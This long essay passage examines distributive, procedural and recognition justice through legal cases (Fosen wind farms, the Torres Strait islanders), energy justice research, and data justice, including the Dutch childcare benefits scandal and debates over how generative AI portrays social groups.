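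### Wind turbines on winter pasture

In 2010 Norwegian authorities licensed two wind farms, Storheia and Roan, on the Fosen peninsula. Two groups of Sámi herders graze reindeer there, each with three families and at most 1,050 animals. In late winter the reindeer live on lichen, which they can reach mainly on high ridges where the wind clears away the snow. These ridges are also good sites for turbines. The herders appealed to the ministry, which rejected their appeal and allowed construction to begin before the courts had decided whether the licences were valid. Roan opened in 2019 with 71 turbines and Storheia in 2020 with 80.

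An appeal court found that the reindeer would avoid the wind farms, that other pastures could not fully replace the lost ones, and that the loss threatened the existence of herding on Fosen. It still upheld the licences and awarded each group about 44.6 million kroner, largely to pay for feeding half the herd in a fenced area for about 90 days every winter.

In *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021), the Supreme Court of Norway unanimously held that the licences were invalid. The justices relied on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which says that states shall not deny members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture. They held that a project violates this right if it has a substantive negative effect on people's ability to enjoy their culture, even if it does not destroy it. Herding counts as culture as well as a business, and the justices considered the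 South Sámi culture and language particularly vulnerable because herding sustains them.

The court gave consultation a limited role. The authorities had kept up a close dialogue with the herders and changed some of their plans in response, which the justices counted in the state's favour. But they said that consultation cannot excuse a project whose effects are serious enough, and that a state does not automatically violate Article 27 by failing to consult. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway court rules against two windfarms finds harm to Sami reindeer herders*, the general manager of Fosen Vind, one of the operators, said the ruling surprised him because the licences had followed a long process in which all sides were heard.

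Fosen Vind also argued that the court should weigh the herders' interests against the need for renewable energy. The justices refused, because a minority's right would offer little protection if the majority could override it for any legitimate need. They left open whether a conflict with another basic right, such as the right to a healthy environment, might justify some balancing. But they saw no such conflict on Fosen, since the authorities could have built wind farms where they would have harmed the herders less. Article 27 mostly rules out trading a minority's losses for other people's gains, whereas a county board that minimises total deaths could make that kind of trade between towns.

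Money for winter feeding did not make the licences valid either. The justices thought this kind of feeding too uncertain to rely on, because nobody had tried it in Norway and it differed considerably from traditional nomadic herding. They did not decide a further claim, that treating the herders' pastures like anyone else's property was racial discrimination. That claim was closer to the status model than the claim about culture was, because it concerned what equal treatment required.

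The turbines were already standing when the herders won their case. Motvind, a group that campaigns against wind power, notes that the court did not say what should happen to the turbines. The government and the Sámi had to negotiate that, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes their agreement as the end of a three-year dispute. If the courts had ruled before construction, the herders could have negotiated over a plan rather than over 151 turbines that were already built.

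### Sea walls that came late

In 2019 eight people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee for themselves and six of their children. The Committee monitors how states carry out the same Covenant that the Norwegian justices applied, but it is not a court and cannot force a state to comply. The islanders said that Australia had failed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and to protect the islands from the rising sea. Salt water had ruined gardens, crayfish had disappeared from bleached reefs, and a tidal surge had scattered human remains from family graves.

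The Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2022) found that Australia had violated two of the islanders' rights, the right to home, private life and family and the right to culture. Both findings were based on Australia's delay in building adequate sea walls, which it did not explain. Islanders had been raising the problem since the 1990s. By 2022 Australia had finished several works on the island of Boigu and planned to complete those on the other three islands by 2023.

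The majority found no violation of the right to life. The islanders expected their homes to become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, and the majority thought this left Australia time to protect or relocate them. Committee member Carlos Gómez Martínez objected that if his colleagues could not call Australia's measures insufficient to protect life, they had no basis for calling them insufficient to protect home and culture. A fairly good answer is that a wall finished in 2023 may prevent future deaths but comes too late for graves that the sea has already destroyed. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin dissented in the opposite direction, arguing that the loss of food, livelihoods and shelter already showed a violation of the right to life.

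The islanders' complaint about emissions was partly distributive, because they blamed a country with high emissions for flooding that affected people who lived largely from the land and sea. The Committee agreed to examine this complaint, but based its findings on Australia's delay in building sea walls. Gentian Zyberi agreed with the result but regretted the focus on sea walls, which will eventually be too low unless emissions fall. ClientEarth's *Daniel Billy et al v Australia* (2022), a briefing by the islanders' own lawyers, calls the decision the first by an international legal body to hold states responsible for climate change impacts under human rights law. This slightly overstates the decision, because the Committee faulted Australia for not protecting people from the impacts, not for causing them.

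The Committee told Australia to compensate the islanders, consult their communities about what they need, and continue the protective work. In its response, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged that climate change disproportionately affects First Nations people and has deeply affected culture and ritual on the islands. This acknowledgement may matter to the islanders, but it costs a government much less than compensation.

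### Recognition as a right to religion or culture

The table shows how each court or committee dealt with complaints that fall under the three dimensions.

| Dispute | Distributive justice | Procedural justice | Recognition justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kettleman City | Considered total pollution, not who would breathe it | Found the report inadequate and faulted the lack of translation | Made no separate finding |
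| San Francisco Peaks | Declined to consider a late claim about swallowing the snow | Rejected four objections to the environmental review | Treated disrespect as a burden on religion and found it insubstantial |
| Fosen | Treated lost pasture as damage to culture | Found close dialogue, but not enough to save the licences | Upheld the right to culture and left discrimination undecided |
| Torres Strait | Counted damage to homes and food, but made no finding on emissions | Called for consultation as part of the remedy | Upheld the right to culture |

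Judges have fairly settled ways to test notice and consultation. They can check when officials published a report, what it left out and how often they met the people affected. But an agency can pass these tests simply by making many contacts. The Forest Service approved the snowmaking after 500 contacts, and nobody had to show in court that any of them could have changed the decision. None of the four rulings required that the people affected have an equal part in the decision, which is one of Hunold's conditions for a just siting process. Even the rules on notice are less settled about which language officials must use.

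There was no comparable test for equal standing. The tribes, the herders and the islanders had to frame their complaints as claims about religion or culture, and what they had to prove depended on which right they relied on. The herders would probably have lost under the Ninth Circuit's 2008 test, because nobody punished them for keeping reindeer or made them give up a public benefit to do it. The tribes might have done better under Article 27, which also protects a minority's religion and does not require coercion. But they would still have had to show a substantive negative effect, and the trial judge's finding that the snow would not physically affect their ceremonies would have counted against them.

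Property rights, as well as recognition, may well help explain the different results. The herders hold collective grazing rights, while the Ninth Circuit's majority stressed that the government owned the mountain. But property does not explain the whole Norwegian ruling, because a state can normally take property if it pays for it, and the justices struck down the licences despite an award of 44.6 million kroner to each group.

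Both successful claims about culture also involved losses that an outsider could inspect, such as pasture, gardens and graves. The tribes could not point to physical damage, and they lost. Nobody in the four disputes won solely because an authority had denied them equal standing. One would expect this pattern if recognition mattered only as a route to fair shares, but also if disrespect were a separate wrong that is hard to prove in court, so the rulings do little to settle which view is right.

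Neither right is much use to people without a distinctive culture or a sacred site, such as the residents of Eastfield. They could challenge the late hearing but would need another law to challenge the map.

The right may also encourage people to present themselves as traditional. One of the reasons the Norwegian justices gave for doubting the feeding scheme was that it differed so much from nomadic herding. Her own group's legal victory might therefore make it harder for a younger herder who wanted to try fenced winter feeding to defend it as Sámi culture. Fraser's worry about rigid identities applies to courts as well as to political movements, although the alternative here was to let the state and a power company decide how the herders should modernise.

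Of these rulings, the one in the Kettleman City case comes closest to the status model, even though it didn't mention culture. A county that conducts its review in English keeps residents who speak only Spanish from taking part as peers, however they feel about it. The judge called this a failure of public participation and had a translation in mind as the remedy, so he did not need to ask whether the residents had a tradition worth preserving.

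### The limits of four chosen cases

These disputes are useful as examples because their distributive, procedural and recognition complaints can be separated, but for the same reason they cannot show how often that is possible. Three of the four groups won at least part of their case, which probably makes litigation look more promising than it is. The equal protection suits that Been reviewed repeatedly failed. According to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution, Fosen was the first case in which affected Sámi parties won in Norway's Supreme Court on human rights grounds against a development project in their area. Ravna (2022), in *The Fosen Case and the Protection of Sámi Culture in Norway*, also says that the Covenant has mattered more in Norwegian politics than in the courts.

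The four bodies also range from a county-level trial court to a UN committee, they applied different laws, and their rulings span more than thirty years. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the complaint from the effects of these differences. The cases also leave out people who never found a lawyer. The residents of Kettleman City had free legal aid, and an environmental law charity represented the islanders.

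The rulings also do not reliably show what the claimants cared about most. The judges never considered the risk of children eating the snow, which may have worried some Navajo families as much as the mountain did.

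## The three dimensions in energy and climate research

Officials and companies make most decisions about power plants and electricity tariffs without a judge ever reviewing them. Since 2013, a growing number of researchers have used the three dimensions to assess these decisions. If the dimensions are a useful checklist, they should help identify injustices here too, even though activists first raised such complaints about waste sites.

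### From waste sites to power plants and tariffs

In *Advancing energy justice*, McCauley, Heffron and colleagues (2013) borrowed the three dimensions from research on environmental justice and called them a "triumvirate of tenets". They wanted everyone to have safe, affordable and sustainable energy, and urged researchers to study the whole energy system from production to consumption.

A researcher applying McCauley and colleagues' framework to a wind farm asks who lives beside the turbines and who gets the benefits (distribution), whether everyone affected could take part in the decision and see the relevant information, including the subsidies (procedure), and how the people in charge regard their opponents (recognition). McCauley and colleagues complain that regulators, companies and environmental groups often deride local campaigners as selfish, ill-informed and concerned only with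 their views and house prices. Campaigners may deserve a respectful answer even if they are wrong about the turbines. In a later paper, *The dangers of recognition for energy justice*, van Uffelen warns that struggles for recognition can be emancipatory but can also hinder energy justice.

The same questions apply to an electricity tariff. Suppose a supplier must collect £100 a month from two households. Dan is out all day and uses 100 units. Rosa is old and ill, and uses 400 units to keep her flat warm. A flat fee costs them £50 each, while a price per unit costs Dan £20 and Rosa £80. Which tariff to use is a question of distribution, and whether customers had any say in the choice is a question of procedure. If the regulator assumes that Rosa uses so much because she is careless, that raises a question of recognition.

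McCauley and colleagues give a similar example. British policy on fuel poverty, the inability to afford enough energy at home, had only recently begun to allow for the warmer rooms that older and ill people need. But Rosa's need for heat is what Sen calls a conversion factor, so a distributive theorist who measured warmth instead of units would notice it without thinking about recognition. A better example of misrecognition is their observation that government programmes had treated poor households as lacking knowledge, and that hardly anyone had asked these households why they used energy as they did.

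Jenkins, McCauley and colleagues later arranged the dimensions as a sequence, in which a researcher identifies the problem (distribution), then the people it affects (recognition), and then the remedies (procedure). Wood (2023), in *Problematising energy justice*, objects that every problem then has to start as a problem of distribution. If officials ridiculed campaigners but gave them a fair share of the benefits, the researcher would find no problem at the first step and so would never examine the ridicule.

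Wood also thinks energy researchers lost the most useful part of Schlosberg's account, the links between the dimensions. Officials who look down on people may dismiss their testimony at a hearing, which makes an unfair share more likely. People with an unfair share then have less money and time for the next hearing. A researcher who only sorts complaints under three headings will miss these links, although they are causal and so do not show whether the wrongs are separate.

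### Restorative and cosmopolitan justice

Some energy researchers thought three dimensions were too few. *Strengthening the foundations of energy justice scholarship* (Wood, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2024) describes restorative justice as concerning the repair of past injustices and cosmopolitan justice as concerning justice on a global scale. Researchers had reason to want both, because distributing future risk fairly does not repair a house that gas extraction has already cracked, and a city can share its clean power fairly while miners in another country work in dangerous conditions to supply the lithium. In 2018, *Just transition* proposed distributional, procedural and restorative justice as "a new triumvirate of tenets", with restorative justice replacing recognition.

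Few researchers have added restorative or cosmopolitan justice to the original three dimensions. In *Revisiting the energy justice framework*, Van Uffelen, Taebi and Pesch (2023) reviewed 179 articles that applied at least two dimensions to a case. Of these, 126 used exactly the original three, while 24 included restorative justice and 17 included cosmopolitan justice.

Van Uffelen and her co-authors treat cosmopolitan justice as a principle about whom justice covers, not as a dimension of justice. The principle holds that all human beings belong to a single community. A researcher who accepts it can ask about distribution, procedure and recognition across the whole world instead of within one country. This seems right, and an auditor would likewise ask about all three if a company built its next incinerator abroad.

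They keep restorative justice as a fourth dimension, although one could make a similar argument against it. Wood and colleagues mention Dutch citizens living above a gas storage site who considered the compensation scheme unjust because it created inequalities between households and because claiming was so cumbersome that it became a burden. These complaints are about distribution and procedure, though they concern the repair of past damage. A separate heading might still remind officials to ask about the past.

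### Ten definitions of recognition

Energy researchers have had the most trouble with recognition. In her 2022 review, van Uffelen searched three databases for articles on energy justice that contained the word "recognition", and excluded those that did not discuss it as a dimension of justice. In the remaining 196 she found ten definitions, which she grouped by their starting points. Articles that defined recognition gave two definitions on average, so the numbers below overlap.

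| Starting point | Articles | What recognition concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision procedures | 120 | Whether people take part, and whether officials consider their needs, experiences and knowledge |
| The people involved | 78 | Who is affected, or which groups are vulnerable |
| Culture | 71 | How institutions rank groups, or whether they respect cultural identities |
| Law | 39 | Whether laws give everyone equal rights and dignity |

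61.2% of the articles defined recognition at least partly through decision procedures. Another 27 did not define it, and 40 defined it but did not use it further.

Researchers departed further from the concept of recognition justice when they applied it to their data. Van Uffelen counted thirteen interpretations, about five per author. In 42 articles, recognition meant a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. In 25, it meant only that someone should acknowledge a problem, such as a minister "recognising" that bills are high.

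Researchers used Fraser's definition little better. It appeared in 64 articles, but only 25 applied it, while 37 covered decision procedures instead. Van Uffelen suspects that many researchers took "participatory parity" to mean taking part in decisions.

If recognition means inclusion in decisions, it duplicates procedural justice. An auditor in Eastfield would have to record under both procedure and recognition that the board held its hearing after the vote. The planning map that marks the town as industrial land would appear under neither heading. This redundancy comes from defining recognition too narrowly. Van Uffelen points out that for both Fraser and Honneth, people can suffer misrecognition outside decisions and distributions altogether. Their agreement does not prove the point, but the case of the churchgoers whom the chair mocks in a newsletter after a fair vote supports it.

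Recognition and participation have been confused from the beginning. McCauley and colleagues wrote that recognition is not the same as participation, but in the same paragraph they followed Schlosberg in requiring fair representation and "complete and equal political rights". A researcher could therefore cite that paragraph to support either separating recognition from participation or treating participation as part of it.

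The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because a definition can fit several groups and van Uffelen found the relevant passages by searching for "recogn". That search could have missed passages that described contempt for poor households in other words, so she may have underestimated how much some articles cover recognition. Still, the overlap with procedure would be unimportant only if she had misread a great many articles.

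Her own definition concerns whether everyone receives "adequate recognition" through love, law and the status order. Love and law come from Honneth, but she replaces his third form, esteem, with Fraser's broader idea of a status order, the ranking of people and groups that institutions express. Energy policy affects recognition through love because a family that cannot afford to heat its home will struggle to make it a comfortable place to live together. The word "adequate" does not specify whether a researcher should judge recognition by participatory parity or by people's relation to themselves.

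The definition would cover Eastfield's map, but it does not fully remove the overlap between procedural and recognition justice. Van Uffelen classifies a decision process that leaves citizens out as misrecognition through law, so someone using her definition could still count the late hearing under both dimensions.

### Who the officials thought the energy poor were

In *Rendered invisible*, Simcock, Frankowski and Bouzarovski apply Fraser's definition as she meant it to study why Poland did so little for households that could not afford enough energy. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they held 30 interviews with 49 experts and decision-makers, and sorted the responses using Fraser's categories.

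Poland introduced an Energy Allowance in 2014. It paid eligible households between 11 and 18 złoty a month, about a tenth of a typical electricity bill, although most Polish homes are not heated by electricity. Only people who already received housing benefit could claim it. When asked who was most at risk of energy poverty, interviewees often named welfare recipients and older people. They did not mention people in detached houses, who by some measures made up 65% of energy-poor households, or people in the countryside. Simcock and colleagues call this omission non-recognition.

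They also found disrespect. About half of the interviewees said that poor households were at least partly to blame because they wasted energy, for example by leaving chargers plugged in. But research in several countries, including Poland, has found that such households ration energy carefully. A senior civil servant said that officials had deliberately made the application for the allowance complicated, to prevent cheating and keep "too many" people from applying. Two municipal housing officers described tenants in social housing as dishonest, and used this to justify not connecting their blocks to district heating, preferring to educate the tenants instead.

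A researcher who looked only at distribution would probably recommend a larger allowance. Doubling it would not help a family that gave up on the form or bring district heating to the housing blocks. Considering recognition changes the advice, because someone who knows why the form is so long can recommend a shorter one and ask the housing officers for evidence about their tenants.

How much it changes is less clear. The officials' ignorance about detached houses looks like an ordinary factual mistake that a good survey of who was cold would have exposed, and Simcock and colleagues admit that evidence was scarce at the time. Money also explains some of the decisions. One city replaced old coal stoves but did not advertise the programme, because demand was already high and officials wanted to protect the budget. Perhaps officials who could not afford to help found it convenient to believe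 that the poor were wasteful. The evidence for disrespect is strongest where an official gave a disrespectful reason for a rule, as with the application form.

### Sorting what people say

Simcock and colleagues interviewed people who design policies. For interviews with people who live with the results, van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón (2025), in *Categorizing experiences of misrecognition in energy contexts*, divided love, law and status order into nine ways in which people can be recognised:

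- Through love, as someone who loves and is loved, as someone whose body is safe, and as someone who deserves the conditions for close relationships. One participant knew grandparents who no longer wanted their grandchildren to visit because gas operations had made the house unsafe.
- Through the status order, as someone who contributes to society, as a member of a valued group, and as someone who knows things. A charity worker joined a consultation on protected marine areas and heard someone say that data collected by volunteers "shouldn't be trusted".
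- Through law, as a member of a legal community, as having the same intrinsic worth as everyone else, and as a person capable of moral decisions. One participant described an island community that lived closest to a new energy development and was the last to be asked about it.

Two researchers tested the typology on seven existing interviews from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. One marked statements of misrecognition using its nine categories, and the other marked them without a list. At first they agreed on only 85 of 238 statements. After two rounds of discussion they agreed on 168 of 212. Only the researcher using the typology marked 33 of the remaining statements, and only the other researcher marked the last 11.

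They conclude that the typology helps researchers notice misrecognition that they would otherwise miss. But the 33 extra statements could equally be false positives. Before the last round, the researcher without the list had usually left such statements unmarked because they did not seem to be about misrecognition. More than half of the 33 concerned love, which is a very broad category. If every condition for a close relationship counts, the damage to the grandparents' house is misrecognition, and so is almost any serious harm. The island's complaint is mainly about procedure.

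The volunteers' data are the best example for treating recognition as a separate dimension, because the charity worker took part in the consultation and still heard people discount the data. But volunteers sometimes misidentify species, so a planner may have good reason to be careful. Van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón accept that an experience of misrecognition does not establish an injustice, and they do not claim that their participants suffered one.

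A list of statements also leaves out the encounters that gave rise to them. *Toward an interpretive approach to recognition justice in energy transitions* (2026) proposes starting with individual experiences, reconstructing the interactions behind them, and then connecting these to institutions and policy. It draws on the philosopher Judith Butler's notion of recognizability, which concerns the conditions that determine whom others can see and acknowledge. Suppose a tenant tells a surveyor that she doesn't want a new heating system because her disabled son cannot manage the controls. The surveyor's form only has boxes for "accepted" and "refused", so he ticks "refused". A researcher who interviewed the tenant would learn that she feels ignored, but would have to look at the form to see why even a polite surveyor disregarded her reason. The article illustrates the method with two short cases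 from housing renovation in the Netherlands, which explain how it works but don't show that it finds more than a good interview would.

### A dimension is not a standard

Van Uffelen, Taebi and Pesch have a more basic objection to how researchers use all the dimensions. A dimension names a topic without setting a standard for what is just. "Distributive justice concerns the fair sharing of benefits and burdens" is true whatever the fair shares are. A researcher who quotes this definition, measures the risk in Eastfield and Westfield, and concludes that the difference is unjust still needs a principle to support that conclusion, such as priority to the worst off. A board that only wants to minimise deaths will reject that principle.

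Researchers often omit the principle of justice behind their claims. Of the 179 articles, 175 called something just or unjust or recommended a policy, but 123 stated no such principle. Another 25 relied on principles such as affordability and availability, which still do not explain when unaffordable energy is unjust. For example, a person who cannot afford to heat a swimming pool is not wronged.

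Some authors built a principle of justice into their definitions. Most definitions of procedural justice, for example, required participation or inclusion. Van Uffelen and her co-authors object that some people would leave nuclear safety to experts, or give more weight to the advice of elders. They recommend defining each dimension as minimally as possible, stating the principle separately, and being open about four further choices: whom justice covers, at what geographical scale, over what period, and whose knowledge it draws on. They call disagreement among defensible answers "normative uncertainty".

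The objection weakens the claim that the framework can guide officials' decisions. Wood and colleagues report that other researchers blame the framework's limited use outside universities on its lack of principles. The framework can also fail to explain a dispute, because a developer who thinks the payments to a village are fair and a villager who thinks they are unfair both have a view about distributive justice. Some people also talk about justice when they are only defending their interests.

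But a checklist was never meant to contain the answers, so the modest claim still holds. Uncertainty about principles also matters less in some cases than in others. A form that officials made difficult so that fewer people would claim is hard to defend, whether one cares about equality, the worst off, or people having enough. Someone worried about fraud could defend some checks, but not the aim of discouraging people who qualify. The choice between one incinerator and two smaller ones, however, depends entirely on which principle one accepts. Pesch and van Uffelen have since returned to the gap between describing what people consider unjust and judging what is unjust in *Solving the puzzle of justice*.

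### Which bay gets the sea wall

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, uses the same three dimensions for climate justice. In 2022 it defined recognition as basic respect plus engagement with different cultures and perspectives. The engagement part belongs in van Uffelen's largest group of definitions, which overlaps with procedural justice, but basic respect does not.

Adaptation means adjusting to the effects of climate change. It involves choices much like those about where to site a plant, except that people compete for protection instead of trying to avoid the plant. Suppose a coastal authority can afford one sea wall. The land register shows 300 homes in the north bay and 200 in the south bay, but it leaves out another 250 homes in the south bay that people built without title deeds.

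If the authority wants to protect as many homes as possible and relies on the register, it will build the wall in the north. But the south has 450 homes when unregistered ones are included, so the wall should go there. An official who thinks about distribution might debate whether to count homes, people or property values and never question the register. Consultation might not help either, because the authority would send invitations to the addresses in the register. Officials are most likely to discover the mistake by asking whose existence the authority acknowledges.

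This is good evidence that the checklist is useful, but only weak evidence that there are three separate wrongs. A defender of distributive justice can say that the authority miscounted and that her principle, applied to the right numbers, puts the wall in the south. She has more difficulty explaining what should happen afterwards. If the authority builds the wall in the south but still refuses to register the 250 homes, their residents are as safe from the sea as their neighbours but officially do not live there. Recognition also supports registering the homes, which nobody would recommend from studying flood risk alone.

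Registration costs far less than a wall, so an authority that is short of money may be tempted to offer it instead. The residents would then have official addresses, but their bay would still flood. They could reasonably object that the authority owed them both and provided only the cheaper one.

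## The three dimensions in data systems

Being overlooked harms the families in the 250 unregistered homes in the south bay, so they want the authority to record them. An undocumented worker who lives among them may prefer to remain unrecorded, because officials who find her are more likely to deport her than to protect her house.

Data justice is fairness in how data makes people visible, represents them and affects the way others treat them. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, proposed this definition in *What is data justice?* (2017).

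### The right to be counted and the right to be left alone

Taylor came to the subject from development studies. Once mobile phones had spread through poorer countries, from about 2005, researchers could follow people's movements and spending without going there. In *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), an interview about her work, she says that development scholars welcomed this, since many poor people have no birth certificate, land title or bank account, and better data might bring them services. Scholars of surveillance warned that such data gives power to whoever holds it. But they mostly studied rich countries, so the two groups rarely talked to each other. Her framework brings their concerns together under three pillars:

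- *Visibility.* Data should make people visible when this benefits them or when the social contract reasonably requires it, but not just because a company can make money from it.
- *Engagement with technology.* People should have more equal access to technology and be free to refuse it. A school or the police, for example, should not make anyone communicate through WhatsApp, because that passes the person's data to a company.
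- *Non-discrimination.* People need protection from discrimination by data systems. In a passage that Data Smart Schools' *What is ‘data justice’?* (2019) quotes, Taylor adds that they also need to be able to challenge it.

The three dimensions apply well to non-discrimination. A biased credit score gives some people worse loans (distribution), may count membership of a group as a defect (recognition), and is worse still if nobody can appeal against it (procedure). Equal access to technology is also a matter of distribution.

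The freedom to refuse a technology is harder to assign to one of the three dimensions. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025) adapts the activists' 1991 principles to computing, and one of the new principles supports people who wish to live without certain technologies. A fair share of a technology does not help someone who does not want it. The 1991 delegates who called for an end to the production of toxins had a similar complaint.

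The interest in not being seen fits the three dimensions worst of all. Distributive justice covers who bears more of the burden of surveillance, but everybody would still have a complaint if a state read everybody's messages equally. Procedural justice may not explain that complaint either, since a fair vote to read the messages would not obviously remove it. Recognition might cover it if respecting people includes leaving them alone, but the usual remedy for misrecognition is to take more notice of people, which is the opposite of what the undocumented worker needs. The capabilities approach probably fits better, since people have reason to value living unwatched, and Taylor herself draws on Sen and Nussbaum.

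This interest also needs a limit. de Souza and Martin (2021) write that people should have privacy when visibility is against their interests. Taken literally, that would protect a rich man who hides his income from the tax office. Taylor's reference to the social contract rules out this protection but leaves open what the contract requires of the undocumented worker.

Opting out may not protect her. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, point to research on how data about one person affects others. If most workers on her street carry phones to the same farm each morning, an official can guess where she works even if she leaves her phone at home.

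### Heeks's five dimensions and four mapping projects

In *Data Justice For Development*, the development researcher Richard Heeks and his co-author Renken divide data justice differently, into three mainstream perspectives: instrumental, procedural, and distributive or rights-based. Heeks's later framework with Satyarupa Shekhar has five dimensions.

| Heeks's dimension | Subject | Closest match |
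| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural | How people handle the data | Procedural justice, in part |
| Instrumental | The results of using the data | Distributive justice |
| Rights-based | Representation, privacy, access and ownership | Recognition justice for representation; none for privacy |
| Structural | Whether power and interests in society support fair outcomes | None |
| Distributive | How equal the outcomes are under each of the other headings | Distributive justice |

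The word "procedural" is misleading here because a careful statistician could handle a town's data fairly without giving anyone in the town a say. Recognition has no heading of its own. The structural heading covers much of what Pellow found missing from environmental justice research, which is attention to the powers that keep producing the same injustice.

Heeks and Shekhar applied the framework to projects in Chennai, Nairobi, Pune and Surakarta that collected data about people whom city planners had overlooked, many of them in slums. The projects brought some improvements, often small. In Chennai the data showed a need for 75 homeless shelters, and the city built 15. Heeks thinks the projects probably increased relative inequality, because outside organisations were better able to use the new data than the residents were, though he acknowledges that qualitative research cannot measure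 this exactly. He still supports the projects, as anyone who gives priority to the worst off should, but the probable rise in inequality is a reason to hesitate for those who care about the gap between groups.

Some schools and pharmacies in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, did not want to be mapped because they feared that the state would close them if it knew where they were. Some settlements in Chennai refused to take part because they feared eviction. As a compromise, the Chennai organisers recorded the problems that informal waste-pickers faced, but not their locations or legal status. People can therefore be recognised in some respects while keeping their privacy in others.

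### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's indicators included the applicant's income and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full contribution, the Dutch authority could reclaim the benefit for the entire year. A family that received €10,000 and lacked receipts for €300 of its own payments could owe the whole €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit only slightly. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused ordinary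 repayment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

Parents could appeal, but often did not know what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The officials who reviewed flagged applications did not know why the model had given those applications high scores, so they could not have explained the scores to parents. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

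In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in its risk model and in searches for organised fraud was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it did not need to assess benefits. A parliamentary committee condemned the whole affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

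| Fact | Main dimension | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Families repaid a year's benefit because of small errors | Distributive justice | Large debts left less money for lawyers |
| Parents got no reasons and blacked-out files | Procedural justice | Officials treated parents as suspects who were owed no explanation |
| Foreign nationality raised the risk score | Recognition justice | More checks meant more chances of a ruinous debt |
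| Parents accused of gross negligence got no ordinary repayment plan | Distributive justice | The accusation also damaged their standing |
| The authority kept second nationalities it did not need | None | The records could be used to discriminate |

These complaints are partly separate, since the authority could have corrected some and left others. If it had chosen applications for review at random, families would still have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt. If it had reclaimed only the €300, officials would still have suspected foreign parents because of their nationality. If it had corrected both, parents would still have had reason to object to the blacked-out files. But in practice the wrongs made each other worse, much as Wood says of energy policy. Parents suspected because of their nationality were more likely to get a debt, and the debt made it harder to fight the suspicion.

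The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies, and in one case stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same agency. The all-or-nothing rule was also a human decision, and judges upheld it. A perfectly fair risk score would have changed who faced the rule, but not its effects on them.

### When an unfair indicator is accurate

A defender of the model might say that nationality was a useful predictor of errors, though it may not have been. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applications come from foreign nationals and 10% of these contain an error, perhaps because the forms are only in Dutch. The other 9,000 come from Dutch citizens, with an error in 5%. If the authority can check 1,000 applications, it will find about 55 errors by picking them at random and 100 by checking every foreign applicant.

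The second method is better at finding errors, but it puts 900 foreign applicants who made no mistake under suspicion and misses all 450 errors by Dutch citizens. Even if the checks did the applicants no harm, the authority would be treating a foreign passport as a reason for distrust. More accurate data would not resolve that complaint, because the complaint is about how the authority regards foreign applicants.

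Engelmann and Susser make a similar argument about generative AI, which produces text and images rather than risk scores. It may describe a religious group, infer which groups a user belongs to, or play the part of a member of some culture. When critics say it portrays a group badly, developers often try to make the portrayal more accurate by collecting data on the group's values and preferences, training the model to match the data, and testing how closely it does.

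Engelmann and Susser have three objections to relying on accuracy:

- An accurate portrayal can help to keep a group's status low. Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. This was roughly true of the American workforce, but it arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job.
- Somebody has to decide what an accurate portrayal of a group is. A developer can invite members to help, but usually still chooses whom to invite, what they may discuss, and whether their answers change the model.
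- Groups disagree internally and change over time, so there may be no fixed picture to match. Suppose 60 of 100 members prefer one description of their traditions and 40 prefer another. If the developer trains the model on the average of their ratings, the model may learn to give only the majority's description.

Some researchers conclude that unfair portrayals are wrong because they are a form of misrecognition, and that developers should judge portrayals by participatory parity, Fraser's standard that people must be able to interact as peers. A model that draws Swiss yodellers in the wrong hats is inaccurate but probably harms nobody's standing. Inaccuracy is still a useful warning sign, since a model that describes a people only through outsiders' ideas may well be lowering their status.

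The standard also applies within a group. If the leaders of a religious minority asked a developer to portray the group's women as unfit to lead, the developer should refuse, even if most members agreed.

### Whether developers can use parity

Suppose women are 40% of the doctors in a country, but an image generator draws only 10 women in every 100 pictures of doctors. Whether the developer aims for accuracy or parity, she should make it draw more women. For accuracy she should stop at 40, but for parity she might go on to 50, if balanced pictures weaken the idea that medicine is a man's job. Users who want to know what the profession looks like might then trust the system less. Engelmann and Susser see reasonable arguments on both sides and say that people should decide the question collectively.

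Parity can be a useful standard for developers even though it does not specify what they should do. Applying it requires judgement, and Fraser says that no algorithm can calculate it. The legal standard of "reasonable care" does not set a number for drivers either, yet judges use it every day.

The better objection is that drivers have courts, but no public body will tell the developer whether to draw 40 women or 50. She cannot leave the setting blank while society debates it, so whatever she ships will be the answer for now. She will also struggle to find evidence, because a single picture hardly changes anyone's standing, and the effect of a billion pictures is hard to separate from that of films, schools and actual hospitals.

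Parity is therefore most useful to developers in clear cases. A system that labels photographs of people of a particular race as animals denies them equal standing, and this is clear without a public debate. Under parity, a developer also can't defend a demeaning portrayal merely by saying that the statistics are correct. In closer cases, parity mostly requires developers to involve the people affected, which helps only if those people can change the result. Recognition then has to rely on procedural justice, because a developer could technically meet the requirement by consulting people without giving them any influence.

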